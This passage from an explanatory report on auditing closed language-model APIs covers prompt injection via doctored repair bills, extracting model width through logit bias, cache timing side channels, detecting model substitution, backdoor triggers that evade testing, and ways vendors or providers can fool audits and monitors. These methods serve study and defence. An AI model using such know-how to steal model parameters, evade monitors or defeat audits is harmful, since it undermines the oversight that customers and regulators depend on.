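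These results limit how long a test stays useful. If the insurer tests its assistant in March and the vendor changes the default snapshot in April, the March tests describe a model that customers no longer use. The insurer can ask for a fixed snapshot, if the vendor offers one, and repeat its tests before switching to another. It would still have to trust the vendor to deliver that snapshot, although statistical tests can detect some substitutions.

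Schwarz's study has the same weakness. It gives the dates and means of access, as Evertz and colleagues recommend, but identifies GPT-4o only by its general name. Even the local model's name is ambiguous, because Microsoft released a substantially improved Phi-3-mini under the same name in June 2024.

Evertz and colleagues also looked for the surrogate fallacy, in which researchers apply findings about one model to others without testing those models. They found it in 34 papers (47.2%). It was present throughout 14 of them, in parts of 19 and probably in one.

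Their attack tests show how misleading a surrogate can be. The original version of CodeLlama 7B, an open-weight model, revealed its secret in 18% of attempts, far more often than any snapshot of GPT-4o. Many people run compressed copies, which store each weight with fewer bits. When CodeLlama was compressed to two bits per weight, the attacks succeeded about 70% of the time. With four bits, they succeeded 15% of the time on one distributor's version and 58% on another's. Compression did not always make the model more vulnerable, so researchers can't correct for it with a simple rule.

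The review has its own limits. Its reviewers agreed only moderately in their first assessments (0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), though they resolved their differences by discussion. Evertz and colleagues present their experiments as illustrations, not as estimates of how wrong a typical paper is. A result from an unidentified snapshot may be correct, but nobody can repeat it with confidence or know whether it applies to the model on sale today.

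### Can tests show that a model is secure?

McGraw told Farrow, "You cannot pen test your way to security." In a penetration test, or pen test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. McGraw thinks it is equally hopeless to try to establish a language model's safety this way.

Livshits (2026) argues for the same view in detail in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, although he is writing about flaws in program code. The most damaging flaws often appear only under a rare combination of conditions. Testers have limited time and must avoid doing damage, so they leave most combinations untried. An attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes, perhaps with a more powerful model than the testers had. Livshits therefore concludes that when testers find no flaw, it is often just because they did not reach it. The argument applies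 at least as well to a chatbot that accepts any text. There are also strict statistical limits on what a clean set of results can prove.

A high score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is no more reassuring. In *No Security Meter for AI*, BIML argues that publishing a benchmark spoils it, because its tasks can end up in the training data of later models. BIML also cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found ways to get almost perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing any of the tasks.

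Fortune (2026) reported McGraw's complaint that many security benchmarks tend to measure how well AI performs security tasks rather than how secure the model itself is. A model could be very good at finding bugs in the insurer's software and still follow an instruction hidden in a repair bill.

BIML recommends looking at how developers work. Over 30 years, software security moved from black-box tests to code analysis and architectural risk analysis, and then to standards such as the Building Security In Maturity Model, which concern a company's security practices. BIML thinks a similar approach will probably work for AI. In the meantime, it wants developers to clean up their data and adopt good processes for managing risk, but it warns that even good processes will not produce a security meter. The security specialist Bruce Schneier recommended BIML's report on his blog (Schneier (2026),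 in *On AI Security*).

This advice has a drawback for a customer of a closed model. The insurer can run a black-box test itself but can't see whether the vendor follows a good process. Cen and Alur's point about model multiplicity also applies, since two developers with equally careful processes can produce models that behave differently. An insurer that relied only on evidence about the process would know little about the model it was paying for.

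The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. McGraw objects to declaring a system secure because known attacks have failed, and tests of ChatGPT support him. Ordinary tests made it look more private than OPT-1.3B, but a new type of input showed the opposite. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests reveal nothing about developers' intentions and can't establish whether the developers followed good practice. They want auditors to have more information when a question requires it, but doubt that auditors often need access to everything. Casper and colleagues set a higher minimum because they consider black-box access insufficient for a rigorous audit.

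McGraw is too dismissive if he means that attacking a finished model is pointless. Nasr and colleagues found a privacy problem that OpenAI had apparently missed, and Microsoft repaired Copilot because outsiders had attacked it. A successful attack is the kind of concrete evidence that Cen and Alur describe.

Most test results are neither flawless nor disastrous. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. As in a trial, the auditor starts with a presumption and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

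In a hypothetical example, a vendor claims that its model obeys no more than 1% of a defined set of doctored repair bills, and an insurer tests 500 chosen at random. If the insurer presumes that the claim is true and accepts a 5% risk of rejecting it wrongly, it needs at least ten failures to reject it. If it presumes that the claim is false and applies the same standard, it can accept the claim only if there is at most one failure. With two to nine failures, the result depends on whether the insurer has to disprove the claim or the vendor has to prove it.

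The 1% limit would also apply only to a random bill from that set, whereas an attacker would search for the most effective wording. A contract that guarantees such a limit should therefore name the snapshot, define the test documents and state which side has the burden of proof.

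## Measurements that reveal a hidden model's design or identity

A contract that names a model snapshot is of little use if nobody can tell which model is answering. Details of a service's replies can help identify the model where failure counts can't. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each word. Response times can be measured, and repeated answers to the same question vary in ways that differ between models. Researchers have used such details to measure parts of a closed model's design and to find services that were not running the model they advertised.

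### The width of a hidden layer

To pick the next token, most of a language model's network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. A final matrix then converts this vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The vector is much shorter than the list of scores, with 4,096 numbers compared to 32,000 in one version of Meta's LLaMA. The vector's length, called the model's width, is a rough guide to the model's size. OpenAI had not published the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

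Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, worked out how to measure the width from outside. If *h* is the hidden vector and *W* the final matrix, the scores are

*z* = *W* × *h*.

Suppose a model has four tokens and a width of two. Its matrix sets the score of token A to the first hidden number, B to the second, C to their sum, and D to twice the first minus the second.

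| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Scores for A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3, 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | (5, 0) | 5, 0, 5, 10 |

An outsider who sees only the scores can see that the third row is twice the second minus the first. Any further prompt will also produce a combination of the first two rows, because two hidden numbers determine all four scores. The number of independent rows, called the rank, is 2 here, the same as the width. If the width had been 3, the third row would almost certainly not have been a combination of the first two.

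With a real model, the outsider sends different prompts until the rank stops rising. The rank cannot exceed the width, and it reaches the width unless the model leaves some hidden dimensions unused. GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, seems to leave some unused. Carlini and colleagues measured 757 and then found that the model effectively uses only that many dimensions. Rounding errors keep the rows from being exact combinations, so the researchers look for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the largest drop came at 2,047.

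OpenAI's API did not return all the scores. It returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens, for example to block a word. Together these features were enough. A large bias *B* on four tokens lifts them into the top five, next to the token that was already the most likely. If *R* is that token, *i* is one of the four, and *y* is a reported log probability, then

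*z*(*R*) − *z*(*i*) = *y*(*R*) − *y*(*i*) + *B*.

Converting scores to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from every token's score, so the differences between scores don't change. The researchers could work through the vocabulary four tokens at a time.

They tried this on five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024.

| Model | Width | Cost of measuring the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
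|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 1106 snapshot | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers kept the two GPT-3.5 figures secret at OpenAI's request. For ada and babbage, they also recovered the final matrix almost perfectly, apart from a transformation that their method cannot determine.

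Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta developed a very similar method at the same time and did publish a figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores in February 2024 and found the drop between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and a few hundred corrupted outputs would have raised the measured figure.

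That guess is much less certain than the measurement, since the width of babbage-002 is not a power of two, and neither are two of Meta's four LLaMA widths. Even a correct width would not determine the model's total size. Finlayson and colleagues note that models with a width of 4,096 usually have about 7 billion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model of the same width could have many more.

### Vendors restrict the interface

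Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. According to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), several major providers removed or restricted the bias feature. These changes made commercial sense because the attack costs about ten times as much if customers can't combine biases with log probabilities.

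Finlayson and colleagues would rather vendors had kept the interface open, because customers could use it to hold vendors accountable. All of a model's score lists lie in one low-dimensional space, which can serve as a signature because it differs even between successive versions of the same model during training. If the scores change but the space doesn't, the vendor has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the network. If the space changes too, the vendor has probably also retrained the final matrix.

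The vendors gave away little by leaving the interface unchanged. Knowing the width does not let a competitor copy the model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences even from recovering the whole final layer. They were more concerned that later attacks might go further. The episode shows that auditors can't base a permanent check on an optional feature. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues found that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned up to 20 log probabilities for each token, while Anthropic and Mistral returned none.

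A vendor could also falsify the measurement. Carlini and colleagues describe a defence that adds extra columns to the final matrix and feeds them random noise, too weak to affect the answers much. They used it to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768. The method is therefore good evidence of a model's width, but weaker if the vendor might have tried to defeat it.

### What response times reveal

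Customers can time a model's replies even if the vendor removes scores from its API. Many companies use prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results for a prompt and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. This saves computing power and makes the reply start sooner. If all customers share one cache, a fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same opening. This can be a privacy risk for an insurer whose prompts begin with a policyholder's details.

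Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, designed a statistical test for whether an API shares cached prompts between accounts. One account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times. A second account then sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and the researchers record how long the first token takes to arrive. For comparison, the second account also sends new random letters, which cannot be in the cache. The chance that two random prompts share even their first 15 letters is below 1 in 10²⁵.

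If the service has no cache, both procedures should produce the same distribution of times. Gu and colleagues collected 250 times from each and applied a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

*D* = the maximum over *t* of [*F*(*t*) for repeated openings − *F*(*t*) for new prompts],

where *F*(*t*) is the share of replies that began within time *t*. With *n* times in each group, the probability of a gap this large by chance is roughly e to the power −*nD*². The researchers set their threshold at 10⁻⁸, so *D* had to be at least about 0.27. For example, if 60% of the repeated openings got a reply within 200 milliseconds, no more than 33% of the new prompts could have done so. Such a strict threshold makes false alarms very unlikely but can miss weak effects.

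Tests of 17 providers in September and early October 2024 found caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared at least one model's cache among all customers.

| Who shared the cache | Services |
|---|---|
| All customers | Llama models at Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, Perplexity and Replicate; text-embedding-3-small at OpenAI and Azure |
| Users within one organisation | Claude 3 Haiku at Anthropic; GPT-4o mini at OpenAI |
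| No caching detected | All tested models at Amazon, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Groq, Hyperbolic, Mistral, OctoAI and Together; GPT-4o mini at Azure |

The timing test found the same cache sharing within organisations that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation described, which is good evidence that the test works. However, it can miss a cache. DeepSeek's API reported that the researchers' prompts had hit its cache, but the response times showed no difference. Finding no timing difference is therefore poor evidence that a service has no cache.

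Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct other people's prompts, because an attacker would have to guess the text one token at a time, and each guess enters the cache and spoils the next measurement. Confirming a guess about a standard form may be easier. The researchers told the providers in October 2024, and at least five changed their systems or documentation. OpenAI stopped sharing the affected cache between organisations. Unlike the batch attack on an altered copy of Mixtral, this experiment found a connection between customers in commercial services.

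It also revealed that text-embedding-3-small, a closed OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers for retrieval software, must be decoder-only if it is a transformer, as almost all language models are. OpenAI had never published this. In a decoder-only network, the calculation for each token uses only that token and the ones before it, so stored results for a shared opening remain valid when the ending changes. In an encoder, every token affects every other, so a new ending makes the stored results useless. The researchers found reuse between prompts with different endings. They also checked that a different ending changed the output, which showed that the service wasn't just returning an old answer.

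### Comparing a service with the published weights

Neither width nor timing shows which model a customer is getting. This is easiest to check for an open-weight model that many companies offer as a service, because an auditor can run the published weights and compare the answers. Companies sometimes compress the weights to save money, which may make the model less capable.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a question about two distributions: do the service and the published weights give the same answers with the same frequencies? They send both the same prompts and count the positions at which two answers to a prompt have the same token. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

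MMD = (average agreement within the reference) + (average agreement within the service) − 2 × (average agreement between them).

In an invented example, two answers from the published weights agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and one answer from each agree at 9. The MMD is 12 + 14 − 2 × 9 = 8. If both sides ran the same model, it would be close to zero. To test whether the 8 could be due to chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and calculate the MMD after each shuffle. If the MMD reaches 8 in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, the auditor concludes that the distributions differ.

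Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts and collected 250 answers from each model compared, or about ten per prompt. The median chance of detecting compression or a watermark (a statistical mark that helps to identify generated text) was 77.4%, so the test would often miss such changes. It always detected a swap to a different model, except for some swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about three-quarters of the time.

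In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one of four Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full weights and a 16-bit version, to avoid penalising a common and mostly harmless form of compression. They flagged 11 endpoints (35%).

| Provider | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
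| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 0 of 4 each |
| Anyscale | 0 of 1 |

Each test cost at most a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together, which passed. However, the team published its code and data, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

A difference does not prove that a company cheated. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, which could mean that Perplexity substituted another model. Its answers also varied less than they should have, though, and a changed sampling setting could cause that even with the same weights. Cai and colleagues warn that the software used to run a model can also produce large differences. A customer may have reason to complain in any of these cases, but the test can't show which one applies.

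### Substitutions that are hard to catch

Cai and colleagues examined how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. They trained classifiers to distinguish the answers of four open models from those of compressed versions, and the classifiers were correct about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better, with Llama-3 70B scoring 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its compressed version scoring 77.8%. Asking a model for its name is even less useful, because the provider can put a false name in the hidden instructions.

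A provider can also send only some requests to the cheaper model. Gao and colleagues' test loses power quickly in that case because the MMD is a squared distance. If a fraction *s* of the answers comes from the substitute, the distance shrinks to *s* times its full value, and the MMD to *s*² times. With one answer in five from the substitute, the MMD is only 4% of its full value. Cai and colleagues found in their experiments that the test did no better than chance at this level.

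A provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. An auditor can make this harder by using new questions that resemble ordinary traffic.

Log probabilities are much more sensitive than text to differences between models, and Cai and colleagues consider them the strongest evidence that software alone can provide. However, they vary slightly with hardware and software even when the model is the same. Many services do not return them, and the auditor needs a genuine copy of the model for comparison.

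*API-TAIL* (2026), a method from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, aims to detect partial substitution using text alone. It is based on the observation that an honest change of settings makes all the answers a little more or less typical of the advertised model, while a partial substitution adds individual answers that fit it badly, so the method looks for those outliers. In its evaluation, it detected low rates of substitution with few queries and kept false alarms under control across a range of honest providers.

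### Who has the reference copy?

All these identity tests compare a service with something the auditor already trusts. Only the vendor has copies of a closed model, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) acknowledges that its method works only for open models because the auditor must run a genuine copy on their own computers.

People who buy a closed model from a reseller can partly check which model they are getting by comparing the reseller with the vendor's official API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the vendor does not offer them. They found 17 such services in 187 research papers and tested three in detail. One of their methods, fingerprinting, matches a service's answers to a set of questions against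 those of known models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Two advertised as GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Errors in the method can't easily explain so many mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on services they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged an honest one 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false positive on average. Some individual matches are still odd. For example, one endpoint sold as GPT-4o mini looked like the more expensive GPT-4o, a substitution that wouldn't save the provider money.

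A fingerprint match is also weak evidence of honest service. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. An insurer that relied on the fingerprint would have accepted a service far less accurate on these questions than Google's.

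Newer tests of resellers aim to be cheaper and more reliable. *KBF* (2026) fingerprints a model by the limits of its knowledge. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved a reseller money and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. Because there were so few honest comparisons, the 95% Wilson interval for the false alarm rate extends to 19%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds reference fingerprints for 16 models and estimates what share of the traffic a reseller has diverted.

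None of this helps an insurer that buys directly from the vendor, since it would be comparing the official service with itself. Suppose the vendor has sent a third of all requests to a cheaper model since the first day. The insurer's samples from January and February would contain the same mixture, so even a perfect test would find no difference.

The vendor's published benchmark scores are a crude substitute for a reference copy. If the service scores far lower under the same conditions, the insurer has grounds to complain. But the vendor may not disclose all the settings behind its scores, and it could recognise the benchmark's questions. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) needs no reference, but it addresses how much reasoning effort a service applies, not which model it runs.

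### Tracking changes over time

The insurer can at least find out whether the service has changed since the insurer ran its own security tests. The simplest way is to save some answers and compare them with later ones, and Gao and colleagues designed their test with this use in mind. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that running this test hourly would cost about $146 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices.

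Their own method costs 14 cents. It sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, partly because other customers' requests share the hardware. The method therefore averages ten replies from each period and calculates

*S* = the average over all tokens of |earlier mean − later mean|.

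As in Gao and colleagues' test, shuffling the replies between the periods shows how large *S* could be by chance. A single-letter prompt is enough because most changes to a model affect all its weights, and therefore its response to almost any input. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They identified nine likely changes among 14 endpoints at Fireworks, for example, and 11 among 71 at Chutes.

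Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to language model services, returned log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found a way to manage without them. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely reply. Many services let customers set a temperature *T*, which controls how random the choice of words is. If one token's score leads the other's by Δ, and no other token comes close, the model chooses it with probability

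*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/*T*)).

When two tokens are exactly tied, each appears half the time at any temperature above zero. If an update raises one token's logit by 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 1 rises only to 50.25%, which is hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001 it rises to 99.995%, so the small change inside the model becomes obvious in its text.

Rounding and small hardware fluctuations make exact ties common, though in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues sent each short prompt three times at the lowest temperature and kept the prompts whose replies differed. They found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints.

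In a separate experiment, set up before that search, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection for 23 days, normally sending each of five border inputs three times a day. When an input leaves an unchanged model evenly split between two replies, all three replies will match a quarter of the time. If the five inputs are independent, this would happen for all of them on the same day only about once in 1,000 days. The researchers also required a change to last at least four days before counting it. Eight endpoints changed. Together's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, showing that on 29 January the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly monitoring would have cost an average of 52 cents a year per endpoint.

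Vendors can also make this harder, sometimes unintentionally. The method requires access to the first word the model generates, so the researchers couldn't use it on two Amazon Bedrock endpoints that hid the model's reasoning and showed only the final answer.

An alarm could mean new weights, a new hidden prompt, different chips or a fault, and the monitor cannot tell which. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An outside monitor might have noticed the problem earlier, but it could not have distinguished a bug from a deliberate substitution.

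For the insurer, the warning matters more than the cause. It can run such a monitor for less than the price of a coffee each year and retest the assistant with its doctored repair bills whenever the alarm goes off. The absence of an alarm is less informative, because the monitor may miss a small change and a vendor could recognise the same few prompts arriving every hour. To confirm that the vendor is running the snapshot named in the contract, the insurer would need evidence that only the vendor can supply, such as a cryptographic proof or an attestation from the vendor's hardware.

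## What mathematics rules out and what cryptography can prove

Such evidence could establish which model is running, but the insurer also needs to know how that model behaves. Suppose the insurer sends the assistant 10,000 doctored repair bills, and the assistant ignores the hidden instructions in all of them. A short calculation shows how often the assistant might still obey such instructions in other bills.

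### What a clean record proves

If the assistant fails on a random bill with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, it passes *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The insurer can rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

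*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 clean tests, the insurer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.03%. If it handles 200 bills a day, that means at most about one failure every 17 days. For a service with a billion requests a day, the same limit would mean up to 300,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take three billion clean tests, as many requests as the service handles in three days.

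The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But the limit applies only if the test bills are a random sample of the bills the assistant will receive, and attackers don't choose their bills at random. Suppose the model has a hidden trigger, like those in the poisoning experiment, made of eight random letters. There are about 209 billion such strings, so a tester who tries 10,000 of them has roughly one chance in 21 million of finding it. The person who planted the trigger needs only one attempt. Someone who finds an effective wording by trial and error can also send it repeatedly, so the failure rate under attack depends largely on the attacker.

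Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant some behaviours that no feasible amount of testing would detect.

### Vendors that adapt to the audit

The calculation also assumes that the vendor doesn't change the model after the test. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens if it does, treating the audit as a game. The vendor first tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree. The auditor then asks a limited number of questions, and may base each one on earlier answers. The vendor answers honestly with its current model. Afterwards it may switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers to those questions, because the auditor could repeat a question and catch a changed answer.

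The auditor wants to measure demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions. The main theorem covers a type of model so flexible that it can produce any combination of answers. After the audit, the difference could still lie anywhere in a range of width

*D* = 2 − (*s*₁ + *s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor tested.

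For example, a regulator might audit a model that approves or rejects claims from 500 men and 500 women. The regulator tests 100 claims from each group, and the model approves 50 from men and 50 from women. The company then switches to a model that repeats those 200 answers, approves the other 400 men and rejects the other 400 women. The approval rates are now 90% for men and 10% for women, a difference of 0.8. The company could instead have favoured women, for a difference of −0.8, so the range has a width of 1.6, which matches the formula.

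The formula depends on how many people the auditor tests in each group, but not on which ones. Choosing them cleverly therefore gives no better protection than a random sample with the right proportions. Godinot and colleagues prove a similar result for models that can fit any reasonably sized set of answers and still be accurate elsewhere, an ability they consider typical of large models in use.

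They also tested four kinds of model on three datasets, with audits that covered 10% of each. More flexible models left a wider range for manipulation. This range came close to its maximum of 2 on two datasets, but the effect was weaker on the third, which concerns criminal reoffending. Simple linear models left little room for manipulation on the larger datasets.

These results concern models that give yes-or-no answers about a finite list of cases, so they do not apply directly to a chatbot. But language models are extremely flexible, so there is little reason to expect them to be easier to audit. The theorem also describes the worst case. Customers would soon notice a company that rejected 90% of women's claims, and an outside monitor might detect the switch from small statistical changes in the output. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need more than black-box access.

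A company can also cheat during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements it found. It did not have to remove scams that the regulators' searches would miss.

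A company may need very few false answers to fake a good audit result. If an audit covers 200 people in each of two groups, and the model exceeds the permitted difference between the groups by 0.01, the company has to change only 0.01 × 200 = 2 answers. The 2026 paper proposes hiding the real questions among many others. The company must answer the whole set in advance, and the auditor then reads only the answers it needs, using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which entries someone takes from a database. Since the company doesn't know which answers count, it has to falsify many more, and each false answer might contradict one the auditor already knows. The company must answer extra questions, but it doesn't have to change its model or reveal anything about it.

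### Sealing the weights

A vendor can give up the option of switching models unnoticed by publishing a cryptographic commitment. To make one, the vendor puts the model's weights and a secret random number through a public calculation and publishes the short result. A good commitment is hiding, meaning that nobody can learn the weights from it, and binding, meaning that the vendor cannot feasibly find different weights that fit it.

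The vendor needs to do this only once for each version of a model. Customers don't have to trust the vendor to keep the sealed weights unchanged, but they rely on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve. Many of these systems use commitments that depend on the discrete logarithm problem. *NanoZK* (2026), which describes one of them, states that a powerful quantum computer would break its security.

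A commitment alone doesn't show that the vendor uses the committed weights to answer customers. The vendor could commit to its best model and serve customers a cheaper one, so it also has to show that each reply came from the committed weights.

### Proving where an answer came from

It can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. Here the statement is that some set of weights matches the commitment and, when run on this prompt, produces this reply.

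The model performs billions of additions and multiplications to write a reply. The vendor can express them as equations, and the error in each equation should be zero. Checking every equation would take as much work as running the model, so the checker combines them all with one random number *r*. If the errors are *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on up to *e*ₘ, the checker tests whether

*e*₁ + *e*₂*r* + *e*₃*r*² + … + *e*ₘ*r*ᵐ⁻¹ = 0.

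If every error is zero, this holds for any *r*. If even one error is not zero, the left side is a polynomial that equals zero for at most *m* − 1 values of *r*. With a billion equations and 2¹²⁸ possible values of *r*, a false claim would pass with a probability of about 3 in 10³⁰. Real systems use a more elaborate version of this idea, and further cryptography lets the vendor prove that the total is zero without revealing the individual terms.

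Some steps in a language model are not simple arithmetic. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) introduced *zkLLM*, which they believed was the first zero-knowledge proof system designed for language models. For many of these steps, it proves that each pair of input and output values appears in a public table. The attention mechanism, which relates each token to the others, has too many possible inputs for one table, so zkLLM splits the numbers into digits and uses a table for each digit. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, producing a proof took 1 to 15 minutes. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took 1 to 3 seconds to verify.

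Researchers have since reduced proving time considerably. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per parameter per token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second), counting only the parameters that the model uses for each token.

| System | Model | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Keeps the weights secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | LLaMa-2-13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 | No |
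| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.56 | Yes |

By this measure FlashProve needs about one fifty-fourth of zkLLM's time, though part of the gain comes from faster chips. Anthropic and academic cryptographers developed FlashProve, and Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each reply came from that model. Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters and uses only about 4% of them for each token. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives the speed as 110 tokens per second on one H100, a high-end AI chip, so a proof covering 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds. Longer texts need more computation per token because the attention calculations grow.

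This still adds a large overhead. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts it at 70 to 95 times. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports 71 to 93 times relative to prefill, the stage in which a model reads text it has been given. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) measured six proof systems and found that the most demanding step varies with the system and the length of the input, so no single improvement in hardware will make them all efficient.

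The insurer could keep the vendor's replies and later demand proofs for only a random sample of them. By the rule of three, 300 valid proofs would show with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the replies came from another model. The vendor can't adapt to this test as it could to an ordinary one, because it learns which replies it must prove only after sending them. If a proof takes 80 times as much computation as the reply it covers, proving one reply in a hundred would add 80% to the vendor's computation.

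### What the proofs leave open

With a valid proof, the insurer doesn't have to take the vendor's word for which weights produced a reply. But the proof applies to an exact calculation with whole numbers, while commercial services use faster arithmetic that rounds its results. Song points out that existing systems therefore prove what a whole-number version of the model computed, rather than the model that actually runs. Small rounding differences can make the two versions choose different words, particularly in long texts. An honest vendor may then be unable to prove its reply, and the insurer couldn't distinguish this from fraud.

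Song's own system checks the real service's calculations, allowing for normal rounding. To save time, it checks only a random sample. If at least half of the work is wrong, each check has at least an even chance of finding a fault, so the probability that all 105 checks miss is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Song uses so many checks because a dishonest vendor could generate proofs in private until a sample missed the faults. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the vendor's chance of success would be at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or less than one in two trillion.

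In return, the customer gets a weaker guarantee. With the default settings, a vendor could skip just under half the computation for every reply without breaking any rule the system enforces. Lowering that threshold to 10% would make each proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The system is also far from ready for a leading model, since one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applied its method, which also checks a sample of the work, to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only in a single run.

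A valid proof doesn't show that the committed model is as large as the vendor claims, either. Each layer of a typical language model adds something to its input:

output = input + *F*(input).

A vendor can choose weights that make *F* always zero, so the layer does nothing. It could then advertise 80 layers, fill 40 of them with such weights, and skip those 40 when answering customers. The proofs would be valid because the skipped layers would not have changed the output. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, call these "ghost weights" and describe ways to exaggerate both the depth and the width of a model. They note that two major cryptocurrency sites have told readers that such proofs confirm a model's size.

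This trick matters more for pricing than for security. An insurer that has tested the committed model knows something about its behaviour, however many of its layers affect the output. The danger is greater if the insurer never tested that model and chose it for its advertised size or for a different model's test results.

### Cheaper checks for people with the weights

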